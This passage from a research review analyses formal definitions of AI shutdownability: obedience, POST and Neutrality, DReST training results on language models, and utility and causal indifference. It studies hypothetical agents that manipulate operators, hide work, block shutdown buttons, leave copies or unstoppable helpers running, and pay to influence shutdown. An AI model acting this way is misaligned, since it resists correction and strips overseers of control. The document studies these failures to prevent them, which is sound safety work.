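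Obedience has the opposite weakness, because an obedient agent can leave the human as badly off as the disobedient one does. Carey and Everitt give a similar case in an appendix. An agent manipulates its operator so that she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants, but it counts as obedient because it obeys every request she does make. She gets −1/4 on average, whereas shutdown would have given her 0.

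The same difficulty arises in computer science outside work on shutdown. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, compare two hiring systems in which an applicant gets an offer if her attributes match the recruiter's preferences. Both systems have the same possible histories. In one, the applicant sees the recruiter's preferences after each round, so she knows which attributes would have got her the job. In the other, she knows only that she should have done something differently. To write a requirement that only the first system meets, Finkbeiner and Siber have to add what each party can observe, which the histories leave out. For shutdown, the missing fact is how the system responds to a request.

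### When the two accounts coincide

An obedient policy always satisfies on-distribution obedience. Carey and Everitt don't say when the converse holds, but a condition follows from their model. As before, i is the information on which the human bases her request.

1. Carey and Everitt assume that the chance factors in the model are independent and that each affects only one variable, so the request and the shutdown have no hidden common cause. Once i is fixed, the only thing that can still vary the request is a chance factor of its own, which affects nothing else except through the request. Learning that she asked and making her ask then have the same implications for shutdown:

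   P(S=0 | do(H=0), i) = P(S=0 | H=0, i), provided that P(H=0 | i) > 0.

2. Her information comes before her request, so forcing the request doesn't change how probable each i is. Averaging over i gives

   P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = Σᵢ P(i) · P(S=0 | H=0, i).

3. Suppose that a request has positive probability in every situation that occurs. On-distribution obedience says that no history contains an ignored request, so P(S=0 | H=0, i) = 1 for every i in the sum.

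4. An average of ones is 1, so the policy is obedient.

On-distribution obedience therefore implies obedience if there are no hidden common causes and the human might ask for shutdown in any situation she actually meets.

Hiding breaks the second of these conditions. When the agent hides its work, the human knows only that the work is hidden, and in that situation she never asks for shutdown. P(S=0 | H=0, i) is then undefined, because it divides by zero, and on-distribution obedience imposes no requirement there. Suppose instead that she asks for shutdown in one hidden run out of a hundred, chosen at random. An agent that follows "hide and ignore" then ignores a request in 1 per cent of its runs and fails on-distribution obedience, while "hide and obey" still passes, so the two definitions agree again.

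An agent can break the condition without hiding anything. Under "show and obey", the human sees when a task is good and never asks for shutdown then. Another agent might also show its work and stop when she asks during a harmful task, but would ignore a request during a good one. Its histories are exactly those of "show and obey". It gives her the same 0.8 and satisfies vigilance and caution, but its probability of stopping under a forced request is only 0.2. More generally, the condition fails for any human who follows a fixed rule and sometimes lets the system continue. She has to be a little unpredictable for her ordinary requests to reveal whether the system is obedient.

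The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If Carey and Everitt's chatbot doesn't manipulate its user, it receives a request to stop only when the conversation is bad for her. A chatbot that sees only the request can't tell a forced request in a good conversation from an ordinary one in a bad conversation, so if it stops for her ordinary requests, it must also stop for the forced one. Stopping for the requests that occur is weak evidence that an agent would stop in other situations mainly when the agent can tell those situations apart from the ones that occur.

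The verdicts can also differ when the model omits a common cause of the request and the shutdown. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, warn that conditioning can let in spurious associations. Suppose a data centre loses power in 1 per cent of runs. The power cut stops the system and prompts the operator to send a shutdown request, which she never does otherwise. If the model leaves out the power supply, requests have positive probability and the system stops after every one of them, so it appears to shut down when asked. But if the system is built to ignore requests, a forced request would be followed by shutdown only in the 1 per cent of runs in which the power failed anyway.

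### Histories that occur and histories that could occur

Because a policy covers even histories that it never brings about, the rule "after any request, stop" can apply to more or fewer histories:

- Applied to the histories that occur under the policy, it is on-distribution obedience.
- Applied to every history that the policy could be given, it requires π(stop | h) = 1 for every h that ends in a request.

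The wider rule distinguishes the two hiding agents because one stops and the other continues after the history "work hidden, request received". The rule applies to this history even though it has probability zero under both policies.

The wider rule guarantees obedience if the history records everything relevant. The forced request must look to the agent like one of the requests that the rule covers, and the agent's decision to stop must shut everything down. Under those conditions, forcing a request only puts the agent in a situation where the rule already requires it to stop.

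The wider rule is also stricter than obedience. Suppose an agent always hides its work and would then stop if asked, but would ignore the request if it had shown its work. The agent is obedient, because do(H=0) forces the request without changing the agent's earlier decision to hide its work. It still violates the wider rule, because a policy could be given the history "work shown, request received". Obedience covers an intermediate set of histories, those that would occur if something forced the request.

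**Linear-time temporal logic**, or LTL, makes part of this precise. An LTL formula describes a single history, which logicians call a trace, using operators such as G ("at every moment") and F ("at some later moment"). A system satisfies the formula if all its traces do. In this notation on-distribution obedience becomes

G(request → F stopped).

Lecture slides by Mike Gordon include a rule of the same type for a lift: if it is going up at the second floor and a passenger requests the fifth, it keeps going up until it gets there. If no passenger ever requests the fifth floor, every lift satisfies the rule, including one that would ignore the button.

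Gordon also proves that LTL cannot express "it is always possible to reach a state where P holds". Let P be "somebody has asked for shutdown". One model starts in a state without a request and at each step can either stay as it is or move to a state with a request. A smaller model has the same starting state but can only stay there. Every trace of the smaller model is also a trace of the larger one, so the smaller model satisfies every LTL formula that the larger one satisfies. But a request is always possible in the larger model and never in the smaller, so no LTL formula can express that a request is always possible.

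Removing histories can therefore never make a system fail an LTL rule. An agent that prevents requests removes exactly the histories in which it could have broken the rule about requests.

Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, asks why anyone would prove that a user can press "q" and then see a "q" on the screen, when we already know the user can press the key. In his notes on the paper, he uses the example of a cash machine and answers that the proof is about a mathematical model of the user and the machine. A model in which nobody could push the button would be wrong, so proving that somebody can is a useful check on the model. A missing button press in the cash machine model is a modelling mistake, but when an agent hides its work, a missing stop request may accurately describe what the agent has brought about. If the model left the human free to ask at any time, whatever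 her habits, it would contain the missing histories, and a rule about its histories would be close to a rule requiring obedience. Carey and Everitt's model instead includes a formula for how this particular human behaves, so the two kinds of definition can give different verdicts.

Computer security researchers call requirements that compare several traces **hyperproperties**. According to the survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), these generalise properties of single traces to properties of sets of traces. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) sets out HyperLTL, which adds the phrases "for all traces" and "for some trace" to LTL. A standard example of a hyperproperty is generalised noninterference, which is meant to stop people who see a system's output from working out its secret inputs. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) defines it as the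 requirement that for any two traces there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the outputs of the other.

The condition that requests reach every situation has a similar form. For every history that occurs, there must be one in which the human has the same information and asks for shutdown. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that adding suitable traces always repairs a set that violates generalised noninterference. Adding suitable histories likewise repairs a violation of the condition on requests, as the occasional random request did in the earlier example.

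However, a hyperproperty is still a property of the set of histories. The two hiding agents equally violate the condition on requests. A hyperproperty can therefore show that the histories are uninformative about obedience, but not which agent is obedient.

To express what a system would do if asked to stop, even when it is never asked, a logic needs a way to describe histories that don't occur. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) builds on David Lewis's account of "if A had been true, B would have been true". Roughly, such a statement is true if, among the histories where A holds, B holds in those most similar to the actual one. Whoever uses the logic chooses a "universe" of histories to search. If A holds in none of them, the statement counts as true.

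The verdict on "hide and ignore" depends on which histories the universe contains. The claim "if she had asked, the system would have stopped" is true by default if the universe contains only the histories that occur, because none of them includes a request. The claim is false if the universe also contains the history in which she asks and the agent carries on. A counterfactual claim evaluated over only the histories that occur is therefore no stronger than on-distribution obedience.

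For a system that runs for a long time, the natural requirement is

G(request □→ F stopped),

where □→ stands for "if … had been true, … would have been true". It says that at every moment, if the human had asked then, the system would have stopped at some later moment. The 2023 logic doesn't allow a counterfactual inside "at every moment". The 2025 logic does, and Finkbeiner and Siber show that an algorithm can decide whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a given formula. They developed the logic to study explanations, and a real AI system has far too many states for a direct application. But the result shows that requirements with this structure are precise enough for a machine to check.

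### Delay, dependence and copies

How S is defined explains some shutdown failures that look like disagreements between the two accounts. Suppose an agent receives a request at step 10 and stops at step 950. If S=0 means "shut down by the end of the run", the agent satisfies both obedience and on-distribution obedience. If it means "shut down within five steps of the request", the agent satisfies neither. A delay, or an agent that only pretends to shut down, counts as a failure under either account only if the designer has defined shutdown tightly enough.

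The two accounts suggest starting the shutdown deadline at different times. The deadline that Gunter and colleagues mention runs from deployment and needs no request, but an assistant that works until somebody tells it to stop fails to meet it. A deadline that runs from the request lets the assistant work, but if no request occurs, the deadline can start only through an intervention that makes one.

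The two kinds of definition do disagree about an agent that becomes indispensable, and this time the relevant intervention is on the shutdown event. Suppose two companies use the same payroll agent. It behaves identically in both, provides a service worth 1, and never receives a shutdown request. One company still employs a clerk who could take over, so a forced shutdown would leave it at 0. The other has nobody, and a forced shutdown would leave it at −20. The agent satisfies caution in the company with the clerk but not in the other. Because the histories are the same, no rule based on them could distinguish the two cases. The same was true of obedience, but here the difference is in the agent's surroundings, not its policy.

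Suppose an agent leaves a copy of itself on another server and then complies with every request. It satisfies the rule "after any request, stop" after every possible history, yet it is disobedient because the copy keeps running. The failure shows up under on-distribution obedience only if a request actually comes and the log covers both servers.

### What a counterfactual definition requires

The extra verdicts come at a price. To apply a history-based definition, someone has to know how probable the histories are, which logs can reveal. A counterfactual definition also needs a causal model, or an experiment that can stand in for one. Kazemi and Paoletti observe that earlier temporal logics could assess only a fixed configuration of a system, and they introduce a logic with an operator for changing it:

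I@t . P≥p(φ).

This formula means that if the change I had happened t steps ago, the property φ would hold with probability at least p. With no change and t = 0, it is the ordinary claim that φ has probability at least p. The paper's examples replace a robot's control policy, but the change could also be a shutdown request, with φ being "the system stops before the deadline". With p = 1 and t = 0, the formula then expresses obedience from now on. With t = 5, it can be used to check whether the run just observed would have ended differently if the request had come five steps earlier.

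The probabilities in a Markov decision process are enough to answer the question for t = 0, as long as the process includes requests, but not for t = 5. Kazemi and Paoletti explain that several settings of the hidden chance factors can lead to the same observed step, so the data do not determine a single answer. Suppose a system stops in half of all runs whether or not anybody asks. Requests might have no effect on any run, or every request might reverse what would otherwise have happened. No experiment can tell these two possibilities apart, but they imply different answers about whether a particular run that continued would have stopped on request.

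Full obedience avoids this problem because it requires the system to stop when asked with probability 1. If a forced request always stops the system, then every run that continued would have stopped on request, whichever causal model is correct. The ambiguity remains for a system that obeys in, say, 95 per cent of cases.

The account must also specify which intervention counts as a request. Take an agent that stops when its operator types "stop" but has disconnected the physical button. If H=0 means typing the message, the agent is obedient. If it means pressing the button, the probability of stopping is 0. If it means that the operator wants the system to stop, and she would be equally likely to type or to press, the probability is 1/2. If it means pulling a plug that the agent can't reach, every agent is obedient, because the system stops whatever the agent decides. The definition works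 as intended only if the intervention matches the means people will actually use to stop the system.

Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows requests of any form. Its requirement applies only in stated circumstances C, because different behaviour may be desirable in others. A formal version would have to specify the set of interventions and the situations in which they apply. An agent that meets the requirement for one choice of C can fail it for a wider one.

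A definition that avoids interventions must still specify what to hold fixed. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard definition of "actual cause" can do without interventions. In its system, each state contains some facts and a list of causal rules, and similarity between states depends on both. In one example, key 3 makes a video game character jump. If the player had pressed key 3, the character *might* have jumped. To conclude that it *would* have jumped, one must add that the rule connecting the key to the jump stays in place, since a state without the rule may be just as similar to the actual one. For a shutdown button, one would have to add that the button is still connected. A definition that assumed this would count an agent as shutdownable even if it had disconnected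 the button. Carey and Everitt's formula avoids this mistake by forcing only the request and leaving everything between the request and the shutdown as the agent has made it.

There is some force to the objection that such a definition judges a system by events that may never happen. If the trusting human in the illustration never asks, an agent that would have ignored her does her no more harm than one that would have obeyed. But obedience is less speculative than the objection suggests, because the intervention only adds a request, which the human can make whenever she likes, and leaves the situations and their probabilities unchanged. Caution is harder to defend in this way, because the company without a clerk would have to risk its payroll to find out how much harm a forced shutdown would do. Kazemi and Paoletti recommend counterfactual analysis of observed data when intervening on the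 real system might jeopardise safety, but the results are only as reliable as the causal model behind them.

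## Can shutdownability be defined by what an agent prefers?

Obedience specifies what a system must do on request but gives a capable agent no reason to do it. Thornley asks what preferences an agent would need in order to leave its off-switch alone, and whether people could train an agent to have them.

### Three theorems about the shutdown button

Besides shutting down when someone presses its button, Thornley's ideal agent leaves the press itself to people and is otherwise competent. The theorems in his 2024 paper show how leaving the press to people can conflict with competence. The first theorem applies when the agent can affect only the chance of a press. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. The agent can also lower this probability to f or raise it to h. Write U for the lottery (the mix of possible futures) that the agent expects if nobody presses the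 button, and P for the lottery it expects after a press. Leaving the button alone gives

(1 − g)U + gP,

while preventing the press gives (1 − f)U + fP, which contains more of U. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably act to cause it. Suppose U is worth 10 to the agent, P is worth 4 and g is 0.5. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, and cutting the probability of a press to 0.1 is worth 9.4.

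Thorstad sets out the six assumptions of the proof:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes more.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care what it did to the button, only what follows.

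The last assumption rules out an agent that dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake.

The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer U to P or P to U. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley describes this as a knife edge. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short run that makes six paperclips and a certain long run. If its preferences are "complete", this is an exact tie, so adding one paperclip to either run makes the agent prefer that run. It then prefers either to stop early or to keep running, in which case it may resist shutdown.

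The third theorem shows that an agent that cares enough about later steps to be useful will sacrifice some value now to influence a later press, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more. Suppose that staying on would be worth 10 more than shutdown at the next step, and that some action now raises the chance of staying on by 0.4. An agent that values the next step at 0.9 of the present one will sacrifice up to 3.6 to take that action, while one that values it at half will sacrifice up to 2.

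### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's way around the knife edge is to give up complete preferences. He proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or **POST**. Such an agent

1. has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, and
2. has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

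The length of a history is the number of steps before shutdown. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. A customer may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No numerical score can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint while one kind scored higher than the other. A POST-agent keeps choosing at random between a long history and a short one, no matter how much someone improves the long one.

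One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences might complete them to protect itself, because someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a designer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

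### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley argues that an agent that would choose at random between stopping early and stopping late need not sometimes resist shutdown, because agents outside training do not choose between fixed trajectory lengths. Whatever a competent agent does, it should give each possible length some probability, because no evidence could lead it to revise a probability of zero. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same lengths with different probabilities, and an agent can prefer one to the other without violating POST.

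Thornley then adds a condition that he expects any competent agent to meet. If it has no preference among several outcomes, it will not pay to make one of them likelier. A customer who is happy with every flavour on a prize wheel will not bribe the shop to bias the spin. Together with POST, extended to lotteries, this condition implies **Neutrality**. Write Xₗ for what option X gives if the run has length l, and uₗ for the agent's utility at that length. For two options that give positive probability to the same lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y if

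uₗ(Xₗ) ≥ uₗ(Yₗ) for every length l, and uₗ(Xₗ) > uₗ(Yₗ) for at least one.

Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

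An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether the run is short or long, and the only other effect would be to make the longer run more likely.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar now, or nothing now and 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. **Neutrality+** settles such cases by adding up the utilities. The agent always chooses X over Y if

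Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σₗ uₗ(Yₗ).

With dollars as utility, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The derivation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among histories of the same length, and that its preferences are transitive and satisfy a weak independence condition. The different uₗ must also share a common scale, which designers would set by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles.

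The formula does not include the probabilities of the lengths. A neutral+ agent behaves as if it were certain that it cannot affect when shutdown occurs, even if it knows that it can.

### Why the proof does not settle whether the agent resists

Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when resisting is "costly", provided that it never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. Resisting is costly when, for each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for the agent at every length and better at some length.

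A further argument is that this condition holds in almost every real situation. Resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could nearly always have used to pursue its goal. Thornley discusses several exceptions.

In one example, an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient site. The agent uses no resources to resist shutdown, so allowing shutdown would not save any. He suggests installing several independent ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

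Another exception arises when surviving after resisting would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose that in the paperclip table the agent expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and survives to the second step. Resisting is now worse at the short length and better at the long one, so Neutrality does not apply. If utility is the number of paperclips, Neutrality+ does apply and favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of surviving the first step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects such evidence to matter less as agents learn how powerful they are.

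The third exception is what Soares and colleagues called managing the news. An agent will see a coin toss. After heads, it earns nothing more and runs to the later shutdown time. After tails, it will probably face early shutdown, but if it survives it earns 3 more. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will keep it running after tails. The robot changes nothing in the runs that end early. Among the runs that end late, it raises the share with high earnings, and average earnings rise from 2.5 to about 3.3, so Neutrality itself requires the agent to build the robot if it is free.

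Thornley replies that building the robot has a cost, and that a neutral+ agent would not build it if that cost were 1 at the first step. On his numbers, the agent would still build the robot if the cost were below about 0.42. He adds that a neutral agent won't incur extra costs to hide such a project, which gives people a chance to notice it and shut the agent down.

### Measuring Neutrality and Usefulness

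To test the idea, researchers needed scores for how well an agent satisfies POST. The Neutrality score of a policy π measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the available lengths:

Neutrality(π) = −Σₗ P(L=l | π) log₂ P(L=l | π).

This is the Shannon entropy of the length L, in bits. It measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, whereas the Neutrality condition above concerns giving something up to change their probabilities.

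Usefulness compares what the agent achieves at each length with the best possible result at that length:

Usefulness(π) = Σₗ P(L=l | π) × E_π(C | L=l) / max E(C | L=l),

where C is the number of coins collected or another task score, and the maximum is over all policies.

Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 10. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin has a Neutrality of

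−(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit

and a Usefulness of ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 10/10 = 1. It expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5 coins. An agent that always picks the long run expects 10 coins and also has a Usefulness of 1, but its Neutrality is 0.

### The training experiments

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent plays the same small grid many times and cannot tell which trajectory lengths it chose before. Each time, its reward is the share it collects of the score available at its chosen length, multiplied by a factor that shrinks the more often it has chosen that length. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can at each length, and simple agents learned to do both.

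Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks. In their grids, a button delays shutdown and coins have different values. They trained agents for 100 million steps with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. Agents with an ordinary reward had a Neutrality of 0 and a Usefulness of 0.667 (PPO) and 0.635 (A2C). With DReST, Neutrality rose to 0.747 (PPO) and 0.769 (A2C), and Usefulness to 0.742 for both. A policy that picks one of two lengths just under 80% of the time has a Neutrality of about 0.75. The gain in Usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice reduced overfitting, because the ordinary agents did better on the training grids.

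The language-model experiments use 2,048 prompts about tasks such as analysing a dataset. In one, the model can deliver work scoring 5 or 3 and shut down after 50,000 steps, or deliver work scoring 9 or 7 and shut down after 100,000 steps. DReST rewards choosing at random between the options scoring 5 and 9.

A separate test measures whether models trained this way also satisfy the Neutrality condition. In one of its 500 prompts, shutdown comes early with probability 0.65 and late with probability 0.35, and the model's work scores 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time on a script that changes the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75 but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because the score is 2 lower whether shutdown comes early or late.

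The first version of the study used two smaller models and reported that DReST reduced the mean probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. In October 2026 the researchers found that their language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. They reran the experiments with larger models, random option order and brief reasoning before each answer. The table gives the new figures from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the table, "ordinary" means the same fine-tuning with a conventional reward. In the low-gain test, influencing shutdown adds at most 0.6 points to the expected score.

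| Model | Neutrality score, ordinary → DReST | Answers that pay to influence shutdown, ordinary → DReST | Same, low-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

All four DReST models kept a Usefulness of at least 0.99. General randomness does not seem to explain the falls. When influencing shutdown would also lower the expected score, DReST models chose to influence it in only 3 to 8 per cent of answers, compared with 2 to 6 per cent for ordinary models. Two models also fell below 50 per cent on the low-gain test, and adding noise to their earlier choices could not have produced that result.

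The researchers take the falls as support for the prediction that POST makes Neutrality more likely, but the remaining rates are at least as informative. With eight answers per prompt, a policy that chose evenly between lengths would have a measured Neutrality of about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b, at 0.88, chooses almost as randomly as the test can register. Yet in three answers out of four, the model still pays to influence shutdown, which the theorem would rule out. Either its indifference does not extend from fixed lengths to probabilities, or it lacks the aversion to pointless costs that Thornley expects of competent agents. The models also only state a decision about an imagined task, and nobody in these prompts asks them to shut down.

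### The request that the theorem leaves out

Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem doesn't include a human request either. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers overall to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything.

Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask for shutdown. The request can change the agent's beliefs, because it is a sign that carrying on may lead to disaster. Many agents that care about avoiding disaster will then prefer the future in which they stop. The request also becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent between blocking and pressing the button unless someone has asked for shutdown. If someone has, the agent violates the theorem's last assumption, that it does not care what it did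 to the button.

The point about beliefs doesn't refute the theorem, but it casts doubt on how often an agent would still prefer to continue. It is weak for an agent that cares only about paperclips, because learning that people fear a catastrophe need not change how many paperclips the agent expects to make. The point about histories also depends on the agent caring about what people want. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the theorem's importance by assuming that agents don't care about this, but he thinks that assumption needs its own defence. An agent that sometimes does what people don't want is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

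Thornley's case for POST contains a partial answer. He doubts that developers can reliably train an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying her is not. Developers might reward the wrong behavior, or the agent might learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards. These problems show that the aversion could be patchy, but not that agents will lack it. As Thornley says, even a patchy aversion would help his proposal, because resisting would then have a downside for the agent in more situations.

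### What indifference to length costs

Thorstad also objects that POST sacrifices performance. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer if he hadn't paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly does as well as it can at each trajectory length and ignores its own effect on the length.

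In the coin example, the agent loses 4.5 of the 10 coins this way. Thorstad points out that adding coins at the end of the long run can make the loss arbitrarily large. With two possible run lengths, the loss approaches half of what the agent could have collected.

That example has fixed lengths, as in training. The loss takes a different form in deployment, where Thornley expects every choice to be between lotteries over the same possible lengths. In his own example, an agent can earn its user 1 dollar by honest work or 2 dollars by theft, and it earns another 100 if it is still running at the next step. Its chance of still running is 0.99 after honest work and 0.01 after theft. Honest work therefore earns 100 dollars on average and theft earns 3, but a neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more at each length.

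Thornley had considered an argument similar to the tax argument, in which a shady character asks for 10 dollars to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen intact than refuse and find it smashed. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But its user may well have that preference, and she bears the loss. Thornley also gives a more practical reply: people can shut down the thieving agent and retrain it to give illegal gains no value, because it won't resist.

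Neutrality+ also makes an agent ignore news about when it will be shut down. If a user tells the investing agent that she will almost certainly shut it down before the next step, the totals are still 2 and 3, so it still invests. If she then shuts it down, she loses the dollar it could have earned immediately. Designers can choose the utility scales to match any fixed set of shutdown probabilities, but the scales don't change when she announces her plan. A safely interruptible robot that people switch off every night has a similar problem.

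Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected task score would match the ordinary idea of usefulness better than their measure does, and plan to test whether neutral agents are useful in that sense. Thorstad asks whether the loss is worth accepting, which depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

### What a preference adds and what it assumes

POST is a condition on what an agent would choose from options it may never be offered, so two agents with identical histories can differ in whether they satisfy it. POST resembles the counterfactual definitions in this way, but the hypothetical change is to the agent's options, rather than to the human's request as in obedience.

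Defining shutdownability by preferences adds a reason for the behaviour. An agent that gains nothing, by its own standards, from running longer has no motive to look for ways to resist shutdown that its designers forgot to forbid. This is close to what Soares and colleagues wanted. It also doesn't require the agent to have good goals. If Thornley's conditions hold, even an agent that cares only about paperclips won't give up anything to avoid shutdown.

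However, a preference of this kind does not guarantee obedience. Neutrality rules out sacrificing something to resist shutdown, but resistance doesn't always require a sacrifice. A chatbot that can carry on by not acting on the word "stop" sacrifices nothing. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a robot can be indifferent to shutdown and still take care not to be hit by a car. On that definition, POST concerns whether the agent hastens or delays the signal, so something else must ensure that the agent stops when the signal arrives.

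Copies and subagents are another gap. In a discussion of the 2026 experiments, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone does not prevent an agent from creating subagents if they help it at each trajectory length. Exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and the agent would not give up anything to hide the others. But Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience is still violated if any copy keeps running.

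Neutrality also does not guarantee vigilance or caution. A neutral agent may hide harmful work if hiding it makes the work easier, and it may become indispensable to its user just by doing its job.

Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals. This works only if POST is easier to instil reliably than good goals. He expects it to be, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe which length an agent chose. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared how well POST and the alternatives carry over to unfamiliar situations.

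## Which objectives make an agent meet the definitions?

POST removes an agent's preference between long and short runs. Most other proposals give the agent an ordinary reward to maximise and change how that reward treats a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt tested three of these against their definition of shutdown instructability and found that each meets it only under strong assumptions. Two of the three differ mainly in whether they condition on the human's request or intervene on it.

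### Utility indifference: planning as if no request will come

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility Indifference*, proposed the oldest method. An agent that loses reward when people shut it down has a reason to prevent the request, so the designer compensates it for the loss. Write R^N for the reward from the agent's normal task and R^S for a reward that encourages it to stop after a request. The agent maximises the expected value of

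H·R^N + (1 − H)·(R^S + f),

which is R^N if the human makes no request (H=1) and R^S + f if she does (H=0). The compensation is

f = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0].

(Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm has R^N where the first formula needs R^S, an evident slip.) If a request has probability p, the agent expects

(1 − p)·E[R^N | H=1] + p·(E[R^S | H=0] + f) = E[R^N | H=1].

The agent's expected utility doesn't depend on p, the probability of a shutdown request. If the task is worth 10 and shutdown 0, the compensation is 10, so the agent expects 10 whatever p is. It gains nothing by making requests rarer, and at its first decision it plans as if none will come.

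An agent that plans this way also has no reason to prepare for a request. Suppose it must first choose which of two helper programs to start. One has no off-switch and brings the task reward to 10. The other stops when the main agent stops and brings the reward to 9. A utility-indifferent agent starts the helper with no off-switch. If a request then comes, the main agent stops but the helper keeps running, so S=1 and the system has ignored a request that actually occurred.

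Conditioning causes a second problem, because the absence of a request can be evidence about how the task went. Suppose the task is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, an average of 6. The agent can build a device that sends a shutdown request whenever the task is going to be worth 2. Given that no request comes, the task is certain to be worth 10, so building the device raises the agent's score from 6 to 10 without making the task go any better. This is another case of what Soares and colleagues called managing the news.

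### Causal indifference: planning for both answers

Causal indifference replaces the conditioning with interventions. The agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)].

It scores each policy twice, once with the request set to "continue" and once with it set to "shut down". The agent can't change the request in either calculation, so it has no reason to influence the human's answer. The device that sends requests is now useless, because the task is worth 6 on average under do(H=1) with or without it.

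The second term makes the agent prepare to stop. Let R^S be −100 if any part of the system is still running after a request and 0 otherwise.

| First decision | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Start the helper with no off-switch | 10 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Start the helper that can stop | 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The causally indifferent agent gives up 1 unit of task reward to keep the whole system stoppable, even if nobody is likely to ask for a shutdown.

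### What the two methods assume

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for continuing after a request, produces a weakly shutdown-instructable policy if four conditions hold:

1. Every first decision that is best on the supposition of no request leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the system can still obey the requests that occur.
3. Under every policy, the human might request shutdown and might not.
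4. Under every policy, a forced shutdown is worth at least 0 to her on average.

The helper without an off-switch violates the second condition. Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee is only the weak one, because the penalty applies only in runs where the human requests shutdown. If she never requests it when she can see that a task is good, a policy that would ignore such a request incurs no penalty.

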